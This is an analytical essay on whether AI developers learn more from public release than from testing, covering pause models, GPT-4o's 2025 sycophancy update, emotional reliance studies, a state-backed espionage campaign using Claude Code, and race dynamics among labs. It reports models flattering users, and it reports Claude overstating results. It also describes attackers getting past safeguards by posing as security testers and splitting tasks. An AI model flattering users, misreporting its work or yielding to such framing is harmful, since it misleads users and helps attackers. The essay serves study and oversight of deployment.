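Suppose a month of research reduces all later danger by a fraction *m*. Let *A* be the total danger still ahead, and *w* the danger of spending another month with the current model. If the laboratory then resumes the same path, a short pause reduces total danger by about *mA* − *w* per month. Pausing to learn first is therefore no longer worthwhile if the research achieves too little, if the current model is already dangerous, or if most of the danger has passed.

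Gan applies this to an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. One is a 75 percent probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. He says the figures are judgements, not estimates.

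At the start of the period, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.386, and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. (A cumulative hazard of *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^−*H*, so 1.386 means 75 percent.) The value of a pause falls as the models become more dangerous to keep running, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good.

Pausing later, when stronger models can help with the research, makes a difference in Gan's scenario only if research becomes more productive and early findings also go out of date. If research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a year-long pause is just after month 9. Starting then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

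If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can make catastrophe more likely. One rule that Gan examined limits the computing power for research on stronger models, which lengthens development by a year. Without effective safety research, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. A pause at the beginning still lowers the probability by 4.7 points, but only because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory later moves through the dangerous stages faster.

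Gan also asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, no rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes. If it is 69 percent as productive, a laboratory could meet both by putting all its computing power into safety research for a year and then following its original development path. The probability of catastrophe would then be 8 percent, and customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so a regulator couldn't know which case applies.

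### Automated vehicles

People can agree more easily on how to measure harm from cars than from chatbots, because they can count road deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, compares two release thresholds for automated vehicles. One policy lets companies sell the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other makes companies wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer.

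RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares the two policies in 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them, and how quickly the cars improve. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths under both policies to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that the lower threshold would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

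Much of the gain depends on assuming that automated cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015. By a rough calculation that isn't RAND's, automated cars doing all the driving would prevent about 3,500 deaths a year if they were 10 percent safer, and about 31,500 if they were 90 percent safer. Having the 10 percent safer cars for ten years would save 35,000 lives. Replacing them with the 90 percent safer ones ten years sooner would save another 280,000.

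Kalra and Groves accept that waiting might cause no additional deaths if self-driving cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but they consider such improvement implausible. It is more plausible for chatbots, because developers can find some faults before release by replaying conversations.

The lower threshold also requires cars that are already safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale, so society gains from the first year even if nobody learns anything. A company would have to establish that before selling the cars, but the report's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), refers to earlier research which found that proving a car's safety by test driving would take decades or longer. RAND's estimate therefore supports selling an imperfect car that is known to be safer than a human driver, but not selling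 a car to find out whether it is safer.

### What a developer would have to measure

In these models the choice depends on a handful of quantities. A developer can measure some of them before release and others only afterwards.

| Quantity | When it favours early, wide release | How well a developer can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the product does serious harm | If it is low | Fairly well for familiar failures, poorly for a new kind of model |
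| Harm compared with benefit | If it is small | The benefit partly, by comparing the new model with the old one; the worst harm only as well as testers can provoke it |
| Chance that a small trial exposes the harm | If it is low | Mostly in hindsight, from earlier launches |
| Chance that research exposes it without a release | If it is low | Partly, by checking forecasts against later use |
| Chance that withdrawal fails | If it is low | The speed of a rollback well; users' dependence only once it exists |

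In the worked example, the choice depends on whether the chance of a bad product is above or below 25 percent, and whether withdrawal fails more or less than a third of the time. A developer can often decide using rough estimates, unless they fall close to those limits.

The two camps disagree most directly about how likely a small trial is to expose a harm. Developers could estimate this likelihood from their own records by listing the serious problems found after past launches and checking whether each would have appeared among the first thousand or the first hundred thousand users. If most would have, there is little reason to begin with a public release.

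Whether a company should make the release decision itself depends on what share of the harm it bears. That share depends on what courts eventually award and on how many victims find out what harmed them. Insurers specialize in pricing such risks, yet Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

A company can time how long it takes to restore an earlier version of an AI model, but no technical test will reveal whether it would choose to withdraw a bad product. If it keeps selling the product, the result in the formal models is the same as if it couldn't withdraw it.

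## What public release has revealed that testing missed

A developer could find out how much it learned from its early releases by listing the serious problems that appeared after each launch and asking why nobody caught them sooner. Outsiders can do this roughly, using the cases that companies and journalists have made public.

Problems that appear after a launch are of four kinds:

- Nobody foresaw the harm, so nobody tested for it.
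- People had foreseen the harm, but the developer didn't test for it.
- Testers noticed the problem before launch, and managers released the product anyway.
- The harm was visible in how people used the product, but the developer noticed it late.

A harm fully supports the deploy-to-learn argument only if nobody foresaw it and a smaller trial would have missed it. If someone had already described the harm, the developer could have tested for it with much less harm to the public. If testers had warned of it, managers mainly learned from the release that they should listen to their testers. If evidence of the harm sat unnoticed in the company's logs for months, public use did produce evidence, but the company learned nothing until somebody looked. Many real cases fit more than one of these descriptions.

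### Misuse of GPT-3

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it prepared mainly for political disinformation. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including medical spam and racist role-play. OpenAI wrote that it either hadn't anticipated these uses or hadn't expected them to be "so prevalent", but it didn't say which examples were which.

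OpenAI had listed spam among the likely abuses of GPT-2 in 2019, but it seems to have misjudged how common each abuse would be. Learning how common each one is still helps, because a small safety team has to decide which abuses to look for, and no laboratory test can measure what users will want to do. The racist role-play is more likely to have been a harm that nobody at OpenAI expected.

OpenAI learned most of this while access was restricted, since it had ended its waiting list only shortly before publishing these lessons. Approved customers could offer their applications to the public, so the model reached more people than those customers alone. Even so, the case supports learning from use while the developer controls access more strongly than it supports opening a model to everyone.

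OpenAI gave no dates for its responses, but admitted that it had been slower to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. It did apply the lessons to later tests, developing new measures of toxic output along with its classifiers for banned content. It also acknowledged a problem it could have found without outside users. It said it had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first saw the model as an internal research project.

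The original fear of disinformation was also justified. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. A developer has to keep testing for the abuse it first feared, even when other abuses turn out to be more common on an early model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

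GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it several times to change its personality and make it more helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt during training, the company scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

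Adding user approval to the signal a model is trained on can teach it to flatter, even if nobody has told it to. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 9 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 8.0 to 5.8. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5. The switch happens when approval counts for about 44 percent.

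OpenAI thinks something like this happened. It had tested several changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear.)

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new version through sets of test questions and safety evaluations. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with the model to judge how it behaved, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

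The test questions and the A/B test both gave good results. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that engineers had made many candidate versions, and that one known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

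HH did badly in the vibe check. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI went with its measurements over its testers' impressions. It began releasing HH on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day.

Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected user reports, including a more dangerous case in which ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday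 it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How clear the warning was

OpenAI's account and the Times investigation agree on the order of events but differ on how specific the staff's warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had more evidence than a vague feeling.

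On either account, people had foreseen this harm. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own published rules prohibited sycophancy in its models. Georgetown Law pointed to test sets that anyone could have used. OpenAI admitted that it had no sycophancy test in its release process, though some of its testers had noticed that something was wrong.

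OpenAI does seem to have been surprised that several harmless-looking changes combined to make the model sycophantic. But it could have caught the sycophancy without predicting the cause, by testing the finished model for it.

The A/B test was already a smaller trial with real users. It failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery does well on that measure. More participants would only have made the measurement more precise. The public launch added users who explained at length what they disliked and compared their experiences. Volunteers could have done much the same, and OpenAI later said it planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users would comment before launch.

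OpenAI took the case as support for deployment, writing that "real-world use helps us spot problems" when changes in tone or style are subtle. Staff had spotted this problem before release, though OpenAI may be right in general. The case is a better fit for Brundage's complaint about shipping known flaws, except that OpenAI's managers may not have understood how serious the flaw was.

### The version OpenAI went back to

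The rollback was fast but didn't remove the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company publicly described the restored version as more balanced.

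OpenAI withdrew HH within a few days but left a milder form of the same fault in place for more than three months. GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with users, became the default in August.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was staff judgement. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had mainly said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called that post "relatively thin" and praised the longer one that followed. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its staff. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI still hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside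 the company to verify them.

### Early warnings about emotional reliance

In its longer account of the update, OpenAI also described a broader lesson, that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Some of its staff had worried about this kind of use since 2020.

At that time an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions, and that some became distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued over whether Replika was too risky or whether adults should be free to use it. The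 two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

In 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened people and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. In 2024, outside testers with early access to ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

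OpenAI learned about emotional dependence well before ChatGPT existed, because Replika was a customer of its restricted API. This is strong evidence that a developer can discover a type of harm under restricted access. But OpenAI could hardly have learned from a companionship app how common emotional dependence would become with a general assistant.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure the problem in late 2024 and published two linked studies in March 2025. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as loneliness, affection, or dependence on the chatbot. No person read the conversations. The researchers compared ordinary users of voice mode with very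 heavy users, whom they identified from daily lists of the top 1,000. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never showed any given sign. The signs were common only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warned that any harm would probably affect a small population and could be missed in a platform-wide average or sample. Because they only observed existing use, they couldn't tell whether any change in a person's behaviour came from the chatbot or from something else in that person's life.

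The second study was a randomised trial, described in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

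In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. For a given amount of use, the voice versions were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, but these advantages faded among heavier users.

The correlation between total use and change in socialising was a modest −0.217, so differences in use accounted for about 5 percent of the variation (0.217 squared). The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but not the amount of use, so the link may exist because people who were becoming lonelier talked to the chatbot more. Jason Phang, one of the OpenAI researchers, told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study" (*How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*). On average, participants became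 slightly less lonely and less sociable, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain those changes.

A trial of this size could have taken place before OpenAI released its voice mode to the public. The trial found an association between heavy use and dependence using only volunteers with special accounts, and the early testers' remarks were a good reason to look for one. But participants used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for less than 28, while some of the people in the Times investigation used it for many hours a day. No ethics board would let researchers assign that much use to vulnerable volunteers, so data on its effects is hard to get without a product that is already public.

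Phang and colleagues also thought that ChatGPT's users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. A month after they published, OpenAI launched HH based on a routine A/B test. The test measured what users liked rather than how they felt, but HH turned out to encourage anger and reinforce negative emotions.

### How many users show signs of crisis

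In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

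The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and died in April. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the first estimates of how common such conversations were. The last column of the table shows these estimates applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

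| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of its users would have been ill anyway. OpenAI based the first figure on signs of an emergency, whatever the person wanted from the conversation, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* took it to mean that 560,000 people were turning to the chatbot for mental health help. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the results considerably. Mental health professionals told the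 Times that the company might be understating the risk. They thought the most vulnerable people included those prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5 to 15 percent of the population.

A trial the size of MIT's would have been nearly useless for finding these crises. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a random group of 981 users has only an even chance of including anyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if one did, a single case wouldn't show that the chatbot had made the person's condition worse.

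To learn that, a developer could compare two versions of a model, as it already does in A/B tests. Suppose one version raises the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from *p*₁ = 0.0007 to *p*₂ = 0.0010. By a standard approximation, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if each group has about 7.8 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² people, which here is about 148,000. The two groups together would be fewer than one in 2,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. Detecting this harm therefore requires a trial much larger than a few thousand volunteers, but far smaller than a full release. OpenAI could have counted signs of distress in the A/B test of HH if it had built the classifiers by then and made the test large enough.

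In October, about seven months after the March emails, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. Between the emails and the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and an improved version in October.

OpenAI's automated graders judged 92 percent of the October model's answers acceptable in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27 percent of the August model's. Those figures probably exaggerate the improvement because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that, in real conversations, the October model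 gave 65 to 80 percent fewer bad answers than the August model.

Some outside evidence also points to progress. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

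The evidence from public use changed OpenAI's tests and supplied numbers that nobody could have worked out from Replika. But the company was late to look for the harm in its own data, even though staff had foreseen it years earlier, and public release alone had not been enough to prompt the search.

### An espionage campaign found by monitoring

Monitoring a public product has its clearest advantage over a trial in detecting deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful.

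The group told Claude that its members worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. It also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude often exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check what it reported.

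Anthropic had expected attackers to make more use of AI. Its evaluations had shown rapid progress in cyber skills, and in June it had identified criminals who used its models for intrusions, with humans directing the work more closely. It wrote that the speed with which the abilities had developed at scale stood out. Before release, red teamers could have tested whether attackers could get past Claude's safeguards by giving a false identity and splitting up the task, but they couldn't have learned that a government's hackers would try this on 30 organisations that autumn. A trial with vetted customers would probably have kept such a group out.

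But the release also gave the hackers the tool. Anthropic learned from break-ins that harmed other organisations, whether or not they were its customers. A defender of release can answer that the group might otherwise have used a model from a company that was watching less closely. Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers used are also crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence.

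After detecting the activity, Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations. It didn't report when the campaign had begun, so outsiders can't tell how long the hackers went unnoticed. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and started developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. These are mainly changes to monitoring, and Anthropic didn't describe a new test that a model must pass before release.

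The method spread anyway, and by September 2026 Anthropic was seeing it among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. Publicly available tools by then supplied much of the software needed for such an attack. Anthropic had a better idea of what to look for, but it could ban accounts only on Claude, and others could copy the method with other models.

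### Why the public record is biased

Companies choose which of these cases to publish. Anthropic described the cases in its 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes the company as saying that it included only the banned accounts it had enough detail about. The study may therefore underrepresent careful attackers, who leave less detail and, if careful enough, may never be banned.

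A lack of reported cases can be equally hard to interpret. Apart from one case of distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model), Anthropic's 2026 report includes no cases of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models. The models' safeguards may have worked, attackers may have found cheaper models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

The selection of cases that become public doesn't always favour the same side. When monitoring catches a spy, the company can announce the success, which makes learning from release look effective. The public usually doesn't hear about faults that tests catch before launch, so testing looks less effective than it is. Companies also have little reason to publicise warnings that managers overruled. Outsiders know how specific the objections to HH may have been because employees spoke to reporters, some anonymously for fear of losing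 their jobs.

A company that studies its own harms can also look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI's October estimates produced headlines about a mental health crisis, though a Windows Central writer knew of no other AI company of that size that had shared such data. Platformer praised OpenAI for funding and publishing the March studies, and contrasted it with Meta, which had cut back on similar research after a whistleblower made some of its findings public.

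None of the cases here is a clear example of a serious harm that nobody foresaw. The calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 may come closest to being unforeseen, but it was a minor fault, and OpenAI's researchers later concluded that replaying old conversations would have exposed it before launch. The lack of a clear example doesn't prove that unforeseen harms are rare, because developers monitor for the problems they have thought of and are most likely to overlook unforeseen ones after release as well. If they do, people suffer the harm without the developer learning from it.

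## Whether competition has lowered the bar for launch

Critics often blame competition when a company releases a product despite its staff's doubts, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. A developer that waits for better evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mathematical models show how this risk could lower the release threshold. Establishing that competition has lowered it is harder, because developers rarely publish how long they tested a system or why they stopped testing.

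### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions.

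A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI first and 1 − *e* if a rival does, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this is above 1.

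Teams give up more safety when they have more rivals, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own carelessness. They also give up more when there is more enmity between them. Safety improves when *μ* is large, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

The size of the lead matters once every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 0.8 accepts a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a leader ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80 percent chance.

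The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to *μ* = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble and a leader that sees a close rival will skimp on safety. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is seldom weak. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

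A newer model reaches a different result about information. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas firms that can respond may hold back as long as each can see the other doing so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes, more realistically, that rivals see a firm's capabilities only after a delay. Competitors then learn from a public release how good the firm was months ago.

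Chatbot launches differ from the race in these models because they happen many times, nobody wins everything, and a bad product can drive customers to a more careful company. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how ordinary companies could still race to the bottom. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, the others do the same to catch up, and this can go on until winning is barely worth it, even counting the winner's reputation and its hold on customers. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) applies the idea to testing. A developer that can guess when its rivals will release has a soft deadline for finishing its evaluations.

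*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence about the motive. Falling behind in a two-player race pushed people towards unsafe choices. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how much time they had left to catch up. But they were playing a game, without the lawyers, regulators and reviewers who can restrain a company.

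### What would show it in practice

If competition lowers release thresholds, a rival's move should lead a developer to shorten its tests or overrule objections it would once have accepted. A launch soon after a rival's move is weak evidence of this by itself, because some rival has nearly always just released something. The evidence is stronger if the people who decided to launch cited a rival as their reason, or if the same company had refused to release a similar system before the rival moved.

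Competitive pressure is also different from commercial pressure in general. A company without rivals still loses sales while it delays a launch, but its customers will be there when it launches.

The kind of source also matters. Documents from the time show what managers wrote before they had a decision to defend. Named witnesses put their reputations behind what they say. Unnamed sources may know the most, but readers can't judge their motives. Measurements can show that testing got shorter, but not why.

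### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had capable chatbots before ChatGPT but kept them from the public. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to give outside researchers access to their chatbot and later to offer a public demonstration, but executives repeatedly refused. Google had also considered Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release, three unnamed people told The New York Times for an April 2023 article that appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

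Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders declared a "code red". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, describes what followed, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still had to score 100 percent, but she said "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might not need to reach 99 percent and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

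Outsiders rarely see a release threshold stated as a number, and even more rarely see a manager suggest lowering one. But Bloomberg didn't report what earlier products had scored, so the size of the change is unknown. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai also told her staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told a group of executives that releasing AI was "the company priority". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that a proposed "green lane" would shorten Google's review of potential harms, and that Meta employees were circulating memos urging faster approvals at their company.

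Google asked employees to try its new chatbot, Bard, before launch. Screenshots show that one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February 2023 an employee asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Then two of the company's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Jen Gennai, who oversaw the reviewers, removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

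Gennai disputed the account. She told the Times that reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the report. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

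A more innocent explanation for Google's change of mind is that it decided it had been too cautious, after millions of people had used ChatGPT for months without an obvious catastrophe even though it was unreliable. That would have been a reasonable conclusion, but the two reviewers had the same information and, having examined Bard itself, still thought it wasn't ready.

Google's review process also had weaknesses before ChatGPT came out and competition put pressure on it. The company had pushed out two leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by early 2021, and ethics reviews were voluntary for many products.

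### Microsoft's earlier start

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, about six weeks before Google released Bard. Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had also objected, warning in documents written ten months before Bard's launch that the company's planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

The clearest evidence of a competitive motive is an email from Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, which the Times saw. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that the difference was sometimes "measured in weeks". But he sent the email in March, after Bing's chatbot was already public, so it is evidence of one executive's attitude but doesn't explain that launch.

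Microsoft's push to use OpenAI's technology in its products began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided that summer that the technology was ready and urged every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and it laid off the rest in March 2023. Microsoft may well have wanted to get ahead of Google in search all along, but that is different from lowering a standard in response to a rival's launch.

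Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that six years of preparation allowed the company to move "nimbly and thoughtfully". When Bing's chatbot began declaring its love for users, another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, made the deploy-to-learn argument, telling NPR (2023) that laboratory tests can find only so much and that Microsoft had to test with customers. Microsoft may have sincerely believed this, but a company rushing to launch could make the same argument.

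In January 2023, the Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releases. Sam Altman then tweeted that OpenAI would not do the same, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

In 2024, OpenAI staff complained that safety testing for GPT-4o had been rushed. The Washington Post reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party for the model before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed person said. Members of the safety team said they had squeezed their testing into a single week to meet a May launch date, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024).

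OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners, as Windows Central reported.

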